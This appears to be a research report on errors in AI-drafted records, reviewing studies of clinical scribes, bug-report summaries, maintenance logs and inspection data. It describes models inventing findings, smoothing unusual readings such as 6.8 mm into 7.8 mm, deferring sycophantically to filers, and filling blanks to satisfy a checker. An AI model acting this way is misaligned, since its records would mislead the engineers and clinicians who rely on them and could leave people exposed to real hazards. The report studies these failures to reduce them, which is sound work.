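The physicians judged that 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The physicians were volunteers who assessed notes on their own visits from memory, without a transcript, so they could have forgotten some of the details that the scribe left out.

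In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had pharmacists wearing camera glasses record 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in the details from the video and sound. Of 2,160 entries, it got 36 wrong and omitted 10. It recorded one allergy to prawns as "nil known", the medical equivalent of "no defects". When the model had only the sound, omissions rose to 358, mostly because nobody had read the strength and form of the medicines aloud.

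The 2% error rate is per entry, not per note, so it can't be compared directly with Taylor and colleagues' 18%. Each interview had about 22 entries, so the system made roughly one error for every two interviews.

The standard of review can matter even more. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. AI reviewers told to reject any doubtful error confirmed at least one error in 31% of the 565 notes. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict review found errors in 28%, while the same model given a lenient instruction found them in 97%. Two clinicians who checked small samples agreed with 32 of 33 confirmed errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, so 31% is probably an underestimate.

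Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits the paper cites. Different review standards could explain part of that difference, so it is unclear from the published figures whether scribes omit more than they invent.

Several of the fabrications have close counterparts in inspection. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the doctor said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash as an examination finding. An inspection record would contain the same kind of error if it reported the condition of point B when a support was in the way. Other notes recorded a heart test as done when the clinic had yet to arrange it, and a thumb splint as applied after the doctor had changed to a wrist brace. An AI tool drafting a maintenance record could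 similarly write "I'll tighten those bolts tomorrow" as "bolts tightened".

The scribes also filled in inaudible speech with invented details. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, one note listed an aspirin allergy, which could have led a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needed.

### Software bug reports

A software bug report resembles an inspection record more closely than a clinical note does, because it describes what someone did, what happened and what should have happened. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had the model Llama 3.2 summarise 80 reports under these three headings. They instructed it not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" if a report lacked the information.

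Three of the researchers then compared the summaries with the reports. They judged 47.9% of the sections incomplete and 12.3% fabricated. Some omissions were inevitable because the summaries were limited to 90 or 180 tokens (short pieces of text). The fabrications are harder to excuse because the model was allowed to leave sections unfilled. Llama 3.2 is an old model, and stronger ones would probably do better.

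The team also trained a detector on summaries with deliberate errors. It correctly identified 95% of the additions but only 38% of the removals.

### Records that people write

People also leave things out and invent things, so the error rate of an AI draft means little without a human baseline. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 AI notes with the doctors' own notes on the same appointments at an Australian hospital. A senior clinician on the project team scored both from 1 to 5. On average, the AI notes scored higher than the doctors' notes for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94) and lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

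The accuracy difference is three points across all 18 notes, so one or two bad notes could explain it. The thoroughness difference is eleven points. It seems plausible that a system with a full transcript omits less than a busy doctor, but this is a small sample with one rater.

People do worse in other comparisons. In their benchmark study, Fox and colleagues found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in all 53 clinician-written notes, with an average of nearly 11 per note.

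In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) looked directly for human fabrications. Observers followed nine emergency physicians through 180 encounters and compared the physicians' actions with their records. The observers could confirm only 53% of the body systems recorded as examined and 38.5% of those for which the physicians recorded asking about symptoms. Software that inserts standard text may explain much of the discrepancy, and US payment rules had for years rewarded longer documentation.

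These unsupported entries mostly concerned parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. For patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, 5% of recorded examinations of that region lacked support, compared with 82% of recorded ear, nose and throat examinations. The physicians usually examined what mattered most. An AI scribe's unsupported entries may not follow this pattern, since the rash in the telephone call was something the doctor wanted to examine.

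No comparable study seems to exist for maintenance records. Researchers have instead looked for blanks and contradictions within the records. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, processed 16,316 records from 280 turbines. In one record, a technician had replaced worn brake pads, but the job was listed under hydraulics and the "action taken" field was empty. The researchers' AI system changed the equipment code in 2,178 records, or 13%, but some of these changes came from a new category for the system that adjusts blade angle, so the figure is not a human error rate.

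*Plant Memory* (2026) describes a month of work orders from a rice processing plant. They listed costs and materials but mostly omitted the symptom, cause, downtime and action taken. A drafting system could improve such records considerably by prompting the technician for these details while the technician still remembers them.

If the plant instead made the fields mandatory and let a model fill them in from the same sparse notes, the records would also look more complete, but some of the new entries would be made up. A manager who tracks the share of completed fields would see the same improvement in both cases.

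### What carries over to field inspection

Gap filling should also occur in inspection records. It has appeared with social media posts, hydropower licences, medical notes and bug reports, and nothing about an inspection form makes it less likely. The rates are less likely to carry over, because they depend on the model, the form and how often evidence is missing.

Evidence will probably be missing more often in field inspections than in medical consultations, where much of what matters is said aloud. Even in consultations, one doctor told Memon and colleagues, "I don't necessarily say everything." An inspector working alone has nobody to talk to and may dictate only what seems unusual. The 358 omissions in the sound-only test by Menz and colleagues show what can happen when important details are visible but unspoken.

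Photographs can fill some of these gaps, but the video scribe worked with good light, little noise and newly printed labels. Models are also best at reading printed text and do much worse on dials, tape measures and small parts.

The noise in the clinical studies was also mild. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played typing, rustling paper and other voices to six scribes, but nothing like a running pump. All six ignored the typing and paper, but one put part of an interruption into the medical note, and two often confused the speakers when more than two people talked. During an inspection, a colleague calling out a reading from another pipe could cause similar mistakes.

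Errors in field records are harder to measure than errors in medical records because most inspected points are sound, while most patients see a doctor because something is wrong. If one point in 200 is defective, a system that writes "satisfactory" for every point the inspector could not reach will be right 199 times out of 200, and spot checks of the equipment will almost never expose the invented entries.

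Omitted defects are just as hard to count. A test with 2,160 findings, the size of the video scribe's test, would include about 11 defects. Even if the drafts contained all 11, the true omission rate for defects could be as high as 24%, because a system that omits 24% of defects has about a 5% chance of including all 11 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

Patients can also correct their records. Someone who is allergic to prawns may notice "nil known" in the note, or mention the allergy again at the next visit. If an inspection record wrongly calls point B satisfactory, the next chance to correct it may be an inspection three years later, and the support may still be in the way.

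## How unusual findings are turned into ordinary ones

Smoothing occurs when a draft records an unusual finding as a more ordinary one. For example, an inspector dictates "heavy pitting" and the draft has "minor corrosion", or the gauge shows 6.8 mm and the draft has 7.8 mm. Smoothing is harder to spot than an omission because the entry is there and looks right, since most equipment has a similar value.

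### Why the likeliest condition is the wrong entry

Even a good model using sound statistical reasoning will smooth an unusual finding into an ordinary one if it estimates a joint's probable condition instead of recording what the inspector saw.

Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 bolted joints, of which 1% are defective. A rust-coloured streak appears below 80% of the defective joints and 4% of the sound ones, so it is 20 times as likely to appear below a defective joint as below a sound one.

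| | Defective | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| All joints | 100 | 9,900 |
| Joints with a streak | 80 | 396 |

Of the 476 joints with a streak, 80 are defective, or about 17%. Multiplying odds gives the same result:

odds of a defect given the streak = odds before × how many times likelier the streak is = 1/99 × 20 ≈ 0.20

Odds of 0.20 to 1 are a probability of 0.20 ÷ 1.20, which is again about 17%.

"Normal" is therefore the better guess for every joint with a streak. A system that records the likeliest condition will write "normal" for all 10,000 joints. The record will be 99% accurate but will list no defects, even though 80 defective joints had a visible sign.

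Training on text in which most things are normal can have a similar effect on language models, although they don't work through this sum. The way the software picks the output can then exaggerate the effect. If a model gives "normal" a probability of 83% and the software always picks the most likely entry, the draft will have "normal" every time, not 83% of the time.

The faithful entry is "rust-coloured streak below joint". "Defective" would also be unfaithful, because the inspector saw only a streak. Someone with more evidence can judge the joint later. Suppose an ultrasonic test next year gives a signal that is also 20 times more likely from a defective joint than from a sound one, for reasons unconnected with the streak. An engineer who has both observations multiplies the odds by 20 twice and gets a probability of about 80%. If the earlier record reads "normal", the engineer has only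 the signal, gets 17%, and may well write "normal" again. The record would then contain neither clue, although each was left out for a defensible reason.

A 17% chance can also be enough to act on. If missing a defect costs 20 times as much as a second look, the second look is worthwhile whenever the chance of a defect exceeds 5%. The drafting system usually has no information about these costs, which is another reason for it to leave the judgement open.

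### Counting what is usually there

Researchers can measure how strongly expectation affects a model's answer by altering a familiar object in a picture and checking whether the answer changes. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows an object with the usual number of parts, such as a car with four wheels, and the other is the same except that the number is wrong. The models chose the number of parts from four options.

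| | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The human figures are majority votes of 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds, so one person would probably do a little worse. But the task is clearly easy, and the models' errors were systematic. On the altered images, the models gave the usual number 39.1% of the time and some other wrong number 11.4% of the time, so the usual number made up about 77% of their errors.

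Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary images, but Gemma 4 31B beat it on the altered ones with 64.6%. A test on ordinary images can't distinguish a model that counts from one that recalls the usual number. If one photograph in 100 showed an unusual number of bolts, a model with the average scores above would get about 91.2% right overall, and that figure wouldn't show that it misread half the unusual ones.

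The models gave the usual number more often when parts had been removed (64% to 67% of pictures) than when parts had been added (22% to 36%). Inspectors look for missing bolts and clips far more often than for extra ones, so the higher error rates are the relevant ones for inspection.

Alzahrani and colleagues then looked for the cause. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a more general word ("animal" for "parrot") made almost no difference, so the picture itself seems to trigger the recall. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 percentage points. Warning the model that some images were altered and telling it to count only what it saw raised accuracy by the same amount. Letting four of the models reason at length before answering added 3.8 points.

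The team also measured attention inside the models. In the two models with reported figures, the parts to be counted received 35% and 20% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Increasing this attention in the 14 open-weight models added only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. The models therefore already had some of the evidence they needed but used it too little. Each of these remedies recovered only about a tenth of the 42-point gap, so an operator who adds "report only what you see" to a prompt can expect little improvement.

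The effect was even stronger in older models. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. All five answered every question about the unmodified pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05%. The two studies used different pictures, so the rise from 17% to 49.5% may not be due entirely to better models.

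One of the older tests used grids that resemble an inspection sheet. Vo and colleagues drew them so that the number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a pattern, except in one odd cell. The models often gave the odd cell the number that its neighbours implied. Vo and colleagues had invented the patterns, so no model could have memorised them, and the expectation came from the rest of the grid. A reading of 6.8 mm in a table with thirty-nine others near 8 mm is like the odd cell.

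These rates will not carry over directly to inspection photographs. The pictures are synthetic, and a giraffe with five heads is much stranger than a flange with a missing bolt, so models may default to the usual number less often in a real plant. *CounterCount* also left out the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, and switched reasoning off in its main test. Larger models did better in most of the model families it covered.

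Models also report defects that are not there, such as the tilted tapes and facade damage in the photograph tests. A simple preference for "normal" cannot explain these errors. What a model treats as ordinary may depend partly on the task. Answers to questions about defects usually report one, so a prompt that asks for defects could make damage the ordinary answer. If so, the same model could record real defects as normal in a routine checklist and invent cracks in a damage survey. An operator can't correct for this by adjusting every record in the same direction, and needs to test each form with both sound and damaged equipment.

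### Lost hedges, milder words and wider claims

Smoothing is harder to count in words than in numbers, because there is seldom only one right wording. Three invented examples show the main forms.

| Dictation | Draft | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "Crack seems to stop at the weld, couldn't see the back." | Crack stops at the weld. | Lost hedge |
| "Bearing's too hot to keep a hand on." | Bearing warm to the touch. | Lowered severity |
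| "The hangers I could reach were tight." | Hangers are tight. | Widened claim |

The best measurements are of summaries that widen a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category without stating a quantity, described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. In one trial, a diabetes drug had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young patients, but a model's summary called the drug effective and safe for young people with the disease.

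For 100 medical articles, the team also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. (Odds are not probabilities, so this does not mean that the models' summaries contained broad conclusions 4.85 times as often.) The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, but these experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and press officers might have done worse.

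Most of the models drew broad conclusions more often when asked for accuracy. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Of DeepSeek's summaries of them, 46 contained one after a plain request, and 87 did after a request that told it not to introduce inaccuracies. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the number fell from 31 to 24, and none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, so models learn to drop qualifications.

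All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and their rates are now mainly of historical interest. The instruction that backfired is still a useful warning, because an operator might add a similar line to a prompt and assume it helps. Some of the changes also matter more in an inspection record than in a research summary. For example, changing "The valve sealed when tested" to "The valve seals" turns the result of one test on one day into what reads like a claim that the valve will still seal next month.

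More recent models still push text in a common direction when they rewrite it. In *Voice Under Revision* (March 2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories under three instructions, which produced 2,700 rewrites. He measured 13 features of style, such as word length and the use of commas. When he asked for an improved version, each feature moved in the same direction in all three models, and a plain request to "rewrite" had nearly the same effect.

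Some of the changes affect what a reader can learn from the text. First-person pronouns fell by 9%. Words such as "because" and "therefore" became rarer, as did clauses in which somebody does or sees something. Abstract nouns such as "situation" became more common. Suppose an inspector dictates "I put it down to condensation because the pipe was cold" and the draft reads "Moisture consistent with condensation". The reader no longer knows whose judgement this was or what it was based on, so can't object that the pipe was cold only because the plant was shut down that day.

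An instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced the overall change by about a third. It almost completely stopped the loss of clauses about doing and seeing, but "because" and similar words still disappeared. An operator could specifically ask the model to keep the inspector's reasons, although van Nuenen did not test this.

The rewrites mostly kept the general meaning. They scored 0.84 to 0.90 for similarity to their originals, on a scale where unrelated stories scored 0.22. These scores suggest that the subject matter was preserved, but they are weaker evidence that hedges were, because removing one "probably" from a 240-word story would hardly change the score. Personal stories are also very different from maintenance records. The features that changed most varied with the source, and contractions such as "couldn't" declined most in transcripts of speech, which include dictation.

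Neither study measured whether rewriting lowers severity. Words expressing emotion became 14% more common in the rewritten stories, and some rewrites added drama that the original lacked, so rewriting does not always tone things down. The prawn allergy that an AI scribe recorded as "nil known" shows that a draft can erase a finding entirely, but a single case can't show how often this happens. An operator that uses severity grades could have an engineer assign grades from the recordings alone, then count how many of the drafts' grades are higher and how many are lower. This would show whether its system tends to overstate or understate severity.

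### One wrong digit in the pipe record

In the pipe case, the wall at point A was 8.1 mm thick three years ago, is 6.8 mm thick now and must not fall below 6.0 mm. If similar pipes at the plant lose about 0.1 mm a year, the expected reading is 7.8 mm. This differs from the true reading in only one digit, and it would pass a simple range check because it is below the previous reading and above the limit.

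API 570, the American Petroleum Institute's code for inspecting piping in service, turns such readings into a date for the next measurement. The institute wrote it primarily for the oil and chemical industries and released the fifth edition in February 2024, according to Inspectioneering. As Projectmaterials' *What Is API 570?* explains, an engineer works out a short-term corrosion rate from the two latest readings and a long-term rate from the earliest and latest ones. The higher rate goes into the formula:

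remaining life = (measured thickness − required thickness) ÷ corrosion rate

Reliamag's *API 510, 570, and 653 Inspection Intervals* says the next thickness measurement is due after half the remaining life, or after a fixed maximum for the pipe's class if that comes sooner. The class depends on how much harm a leak would do. When the remaining life is under four years, the interval may be the full remaining life, up to two years. Under these rules, the two readings lead to very different due dates.

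| | True reading: 6.8 mm | Smoothed reading: 7.8 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in three years | 1.3 mm | 0.3 mm |
| Corrosion rate | 0.43 mm a year | 0.10 mm a year |
| Wall to spare | 0.8 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Remaining life | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| Longest wait before the next measurement | 1.8 years | 9 years, or the class maximum if shorter |

Recording the wall as 1 mm too thick makes the calculated remaining life almost ten times as long, because a higher reading both leaves more wall to spare and lowers the calculated corrosion rate. As the recorded value approaches the old 8.1 mm, that rate approaches zero and the remaining life grows without limit. Smoothing towards the previous reading is therefore about the worst error this record could contain. An error of the same size in the other direction, 5.8 mm, would put the recorded thickness below its limit and prompt an immediate recheck of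 the pipe.

If the wall keeps losing 0.43 mm a year, it will reach its 6.0 mm limit in about 22 months. After nine years it would be down to 2.9 mm, if it had not leaked by then. A class maximum of five years, for example, would shorten the wait, but the wall would still spend more than three of those years below its limit.

Using the higher rate protects against one kind of smoothing. Suppose the pipe was 8.6 mm thick when new, ten years before the 8.1 mm reading. Averaged over all 13 years, the loss is only 0.14 mm a year, which would give a remaining life of almost six years. The code requires the higher short-term rate, so a decade of slow wear can't hide the recent change. But both rates depend on the latest reading, so the rule doesn't protect against a draft that has changed that reading.

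A sudden loss of 1.3 mm could be a measurement error, so it makes sense for a drafting system to point out the drop and ask the inspector to measure again before leaving. If the second reading is also 6.8 mm, the record can include both readings. If nobody can repeat the measurement, the entry should still be 6.8 mm, with a note that it is inconsistent with the earlier reading.

### Editing and cleaning old records

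Records rarely stay as they were filed. Staff move them to new databases, merge them into equipment histories and reuse them in the package for the next job. A language model can do all of these tasks, and it could change a finding each time.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures the damage from repeated editing. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional fields and reversible edits. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merges them again. The result should have the same content as the original, so any difference in meaning is damage. The table gives scores for four of the 19 models, where 100 means no change in meaning.

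| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

About 80% of the damage came from a few steps that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, while many other steps left the document almost intact. With GPT-5.4, 55% of the runs had such a drop within 20 edits, but only 14% had one in the first two edits. Someone who checks the first few edits and finds nothing wrong may trust the system too much.

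Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly kept entries but altered them. The strongest models' errors are therefore harder to find with simple checks. A program that counts thickness readings before and after an edit will detect a missing reading, but not one changed from 6.8 to 7.8.

Longer documents had lower final scores. With GPT-5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 and those of about 10,000 scored 59.9. Giving the model tools to read and write files and run code did not improve its final score, which was 68.3 with them. Leaving out related documents that the edits did not require, such as an expense policy supplied with a ledger, raised the score from 71.5 to 77.8. A system that edits one pipe's record should therefore probably not receive the whole unit's history.

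Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions that this was a stress test with little human checking between steps and a simple set of tools. Real products can reduce the damage with verification and specialised software. Newer models probably do better too, since GPT-5.4 scored 71.5 only 16 months after GPT-4o scored 14.7. Few inspection records will go through 20 such drastic edits, but some will pass through several systems over a pipe's lifetime, with nobody comparing the latest version with the first.

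Laban and colleagues did not report whether the altered entries became more ordinary. Even if the changes were random, human review would tend to leave the ordinary-looking ones, so the result could look much like smoothing. A reviewer will correct a wall thickness of 68 mm or 0.8 mm but let 7.8 mm pass.

One precaution is to limit what an editing system can change. *RevGuard* (2026) gives the example of a system asked to change a paper's title. While it works, a co-author revises another section. The system then overwrites the whole file using the copy it read at the start, which erases the revision. In a maintenance database, a request to correct a date could undo an inspector's corrected reading in the same way. *RevGuard* specifies in advance which parts of the document the system may change, and the system can't quietly extend this permission during the job.

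Cleaning records is riskier than other editing because its purpose is to remove oddities. Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues (2025), in *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance*, tested language models as agents that repair vehicle maintenance logs. They generated clean records for a fictional fleet and inserted six types of error, such as misspelt part names, empty fields and wrong completion dates. The agents handled general errors well but struggled with those that required specialist knowledge.

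A good correction relies on separate evidence. In one example, the log shows a repair ending on 21 June, but the odometer shows that the vehicle stood still from 16 to 20 June and covered 108 km on the 21st. The completion date is therefore probably wrong, and anyone can check why. In another example, the component field is empty and the description is "Repaired air conditioning". The expected correction is to enter "Compressor". An agent might infer this from the workshop's list of services, but the damaged record doesn't mention a compressor, so the corrected entry would present a guess as a finding.

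The fictional fleet was also uniform by design. All its vehicles were the same model, had the same pattern of use and went in for repair at most once. An odd entry in such data is usually an error, so the test reveals little about whether an agent would leave the record of a rare but real fault unchanged. To find out, Dimidov and colleagues would have to add correct records that look wrong and count how many the agents change.

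Software that checks a model's work can also cause this kind of harm. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026), a checker called Jev reviewed spreadsheets that language models had edited. It raised the success rate of the weaker GPT-5.4 mini from 60% to 66%, but lowered that of GPT-6.1 Sol from 88% to 81%. In one task, Sol had correctly left some cells blank. Jev rejected them, and Sol then filled them with the word "Keep", which made the answer wrong. If nobody measured point B, a checker that treats blanks as mistakes could similarly lead a model to fill in that entry on the inspection sheet.

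A cleaning agent would have difficulty with the pipe if the draft had already changed 6.8 mm to 7.8 mm. Suppose someone measures point A again three years later, and the wall has lost another 1.3 mm. The gauge shows 5.5 mm, half a millimetre below the limit. But the stored readings are 8.1 and 7.8 mm, so the trend would give 7.5 mm, and 5.5 looks like a typing error. If the agent changes 5.5 to 7.5, the history becomes 8.1, 7.8, 7.5, and the calculated remaining life is 15 years.

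## Deference to the filer, and deliberate falsification

A draft can also go wrong when the AI defers to the filer. For example, the filer may call a valve fine when a photograph from the same visit shows corrosion. The entry "valve in good condition" then has some support from the filer's statement, but it omits the corrosion.

### Why models side with the filer

Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for the wider tendency of language models to go along with a user's views at the expense of sound judgement. The older explanation is that developers train models to produce the kind of answer people choose when shown several, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that models trained this way admitted mistakes they had not made, slanted feedback towards the user's opinions and repeated the user's errors.

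Approval-seeking may be only part of the cause. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added a false assertion to factual questions. Models adopted the assertion even when the prompt attributed it to someone other than the user. When an apparently reliable source contradicted the user in the same prompt, the models agreed with the source more often than with the user. On this account, a model treats whatever is in its prompt as information and gives unsupported claims too much weight.

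If that is right, an operator could reduce deference to the filer by labelling each piece of evidence with its origin, such as "reading from ultrasonic gauge". Labelling should help less with photographs, because a photograph contains no written claim that could conflict with the filer's.

The drafting task also encourages deference to the filer. The system is instructed to write up what the inspector dictated, and a helpful assistant doesn't usually contradict the person it is writing for. If the dictation comes first in the prompt, the model has already read "valve fine" when it processes the brown patch in the photograph. None of these experiments isolates the effect of order, but some cheaper models in the REALITYBENCH test reported more defects when they had to give a verdict first, so early words can affect later findings.

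### When the text and the picture disagree

In *PENDULUM* (2025), two models correctly counted three soccer players in a picture, but both answered two when the prompt contained the incorrect hint "two players". Both could evidently detect the third player, so a failure of perception doesn't explain the error.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested how the firmness of a false statement affects models' answers. Models answered questions about images that showed something abnormal, first without text and then with false text that was worded increasingly firmly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the six models.

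| Model | No text | Weak false text | Medium | Firmest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 48.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 66.7 |

Mildly worded false text made GPT-5.1 more accurate, perhaps because the model can use even a wrong remark to find the part of the picture that matters. But the most firmly worded false text reduced its accuracy to 7.9%. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate with false text than without it, however firm the wording.

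A judge also checked whether each answer contained the false claim. When the models received the image and text together, GPT-5.1's answers contained the claim in 92.0% of cases, compared with 14.2% for Qwen3-Instruct. Replacing the joint prompt with the researchers' own method, S2VA, reduced GPT-5.1's rate to 8.4%. Kimi-K2.5's rate with S2VA was still 29.1%.

GPT-5.1 is several releases behind OpenAI's current models, so the 92% figure does not predict how a system bought today will behave. The variation between models and wordings is more useful. "Looks a bit rusty, probably fine" and "valve fine" could have opposite effects on the same model, so an operator who tests only the cautious wording could conclude that the filer's remarks help.

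Deference can also change what a model reports seeing. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists four signs of this in a model's written reasoning. The model may describe the picture in a way that fits the user's mistaken belief, for example by calling corrosion "discolouration". It may treat the belief as a reason to reconsider instead of testing it against the picture. It may reach the right answer and then reverse it without new visual evidence. Or it may acknowledge the right answer and then construct another reading of the picture to suit the user. If the draft mentions only "discolouration" and never "corrosion", nobody reading it would suspect a conflict.

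Tests can miss milder forms of deference. *SPINE* (2026), a benchmark in which a user presses a model over many turns to accept something false, counts a "collapse" only if the model asserts the falsehood in its own voice as a general truth. It therefore separately measures replies that adopt the user's framing and no longer state the correct fact. The equivalent in a maintenance record would be "Valve inspected, job closed", which makes no false claim about the valve's condition but no longer mentions the corrosion.

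A filer may also object after seeing the draft. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) had models make moral judgements about images, then disputed those judgements without offering new evidence. On average, open models gave in in 33.5% to 42.9% of cases, and proprietary models did so in 7.3% to 16.4%. The more effective of two remedies, which adds written step-by-step reasoning, cut the rate from 27% to 0.7% on one set of images and from 61% to 2.2% on another.

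Moral judgements are very different from inspection findings, but one of the other results probably applies to both. A model's initial accuracy had little to do with how well it resisted pressure, and the models that corrected more of their own errors under pressure also introduced more new ones. A filer who objects to the word "corrosion" may be right, so an operator shouldn't simply choose the model that gives way least.

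### One valve, four drafts

In an invented case, a technician services a valve and dictates:

> Valve fine, close the job.

The attached photograph shows brown, flaking metal around the bolts that hold down the valve's cover. The drafting system can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the system writes |
|---|---|
| Adopt the statement | Valve in satisfactory condition. Job closed. |
| Override it | Valve corroded. Job remains open. |
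| Record both | Filer's assessment: valve fine. Photograph: brown flaking around cover bolts. CONFLICT: filer has not commented on the flaking. |
| Ask the filer | The photograph shows brown flaking around the cover bolts. Did you check them, and what did you find? |

Suppose filers report the valve as sound in 1,000 jobs, but 10 of those valves have corrosion that belongs in the record. The software detects it in 8 of the 10 photographs. It also reports corrosion on 5% of the 990 sound valves, which is about 50 false alarms. The software's result differs from the filer's report in about 58 jobs, and the filer is right in about 50 of them.

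Adopting every statement gives 10 wrong records, all for corroded valves. Overriding every statement that conflicts with the photograph gives 52, but only 2 of those are for corroded valves, which the software missed. The other 50 are false alarms. Asking filers about each conflict takes 58 questions, fewer than six per hundred jobs, and leaves only the two missed valves wrong if the filers check and answer correctly.

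A false-alarm rate of 5% may also be generous, given how often models reported facade damage that was not there.

Asking the technician works best while they are still beside the valve and can scrape the bolts with a wire brush. They might answer "surface rust, I scraped it and the metal underneath is sound", which gives the record a finding it lacked. If they only say "yes, it's fine", or have left and can't be reached, the conflict remains and both pieces of evidence belong in the record.

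### What the filer observed and what the filer concluded

There is a good case for deferring to the filer, who was there and could turn the handwheel, smell a leak and scrape the rust. The photograph shows one side of the valve in one light, and models often misread photographs. The filer is also legally responsible for the record, and software that overrides them would put their signature under an opinion they don't hold.

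Deference also protects unusual findings. When the inspector at the pipe dictates 6.8 mm and similar pipes suggest 7.8 mm, the system should record 6.8 mm. A system made generally sceptical of filers might replace that reading with the expected one, so an operator who tries to reduce deference this way could get more smoothing.

It helps to separate observations from conclusions. A photograph can't contradict the observation "the handwheel turned freely", but other people can compare the conclusion "valve fine" with the evidence. The dictation in the valve case consists of a conclusion and an instruction, with nothing that the technician saw, touched or smelled, so the best argument for deference hardly applies to it.

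Observation and judgement aren't always easy to separate. For example, "surface rust only" sounds like an observation but includes a judgement about the metal underneath. A practical test is to ask what the filer must have done to know it. The filer can know that the rust is shallow from scraping the bolts, but not from looking at them from two metres away. If the dictation doesn't make clear what the filer did, the draft can quote the words and attribute them to the filer.

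The filer's legal responsibility is a good reason to let them decide, but not a good reason to omit the photograph from the draft. Filers can only answer for a conflict they have seen, and the draft may be their last chance to see it before they sign.

### How people falsified records before AI

The argument for deference also assumes that the filer is honest and did the work. Official investigations have found large numbers of false records, most of them from before language models were common.

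On 29 July 2016, a Washington Metro train with 63 passengers derailed at a crossover near East Falls Church, Virginia, and three people reported injuries. US accident investigators found that 16 of the 18 crossties near the derailment did not meet track safety standards, according to Progressive Railroading (2016). Every monthly switch inspection report for the crossover since January 2015 had recorded 15 deteriorating ties.

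The reports had therefore mentioned a serious defect, but inspectors were copying the entry. WTOP's *Metro track inspectors copied old reports at site of derailment* (2016) describes identical track measurements that seemed to go back to 2011, although track normally shifts slightly each month as trains run over it. Metro's own review concluded that some employees had falsified inspection records. In *GM/CEO statement before Metro Board Safety Committee*, Wiedefeld (2016) announced disciplinary action involving 28 people, including managers, nearly half of the track inspection department.

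The interviews show how this became routine. One inspector told investigators that his supervisors had sometimes assigned him far more switches than he could reach in the time, that much of the report was preprinted, and that he had been told not to change the measurements. An inspector also admitted skipping some inspections when it rained or when he had too many to do. Another described colleagues recording "red" defects, which usually require repairs or slower trains, as "yellow". He said supervisors would ask why nobody had found the problem earlier. Recording red defects as yellow understates their severity, as smoothing does in a draft.

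The second case concerns buried gas and electricity lines in California. When someone plans to dig, the utility PG&E normally has two working days to mark its lines at the site. Each request creates a ticket, and PG&E records whether it responded on time. *Presiding Officer's Decision of ALJ Allen* (Allen, 2020), a ruling by an administrative law judge at the state's utilities commission, describes what happened to those records.

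PG&E's records showed 34,998 late tickets from 2012 to February 2017. The company's consultants estimated there could have been as many as 170,135, so the records may have included only about one late ticket in five. The estimate was more likely too high than too low. Late responses contributed to 67 accidents in which excavators hit PG&E gas lines.

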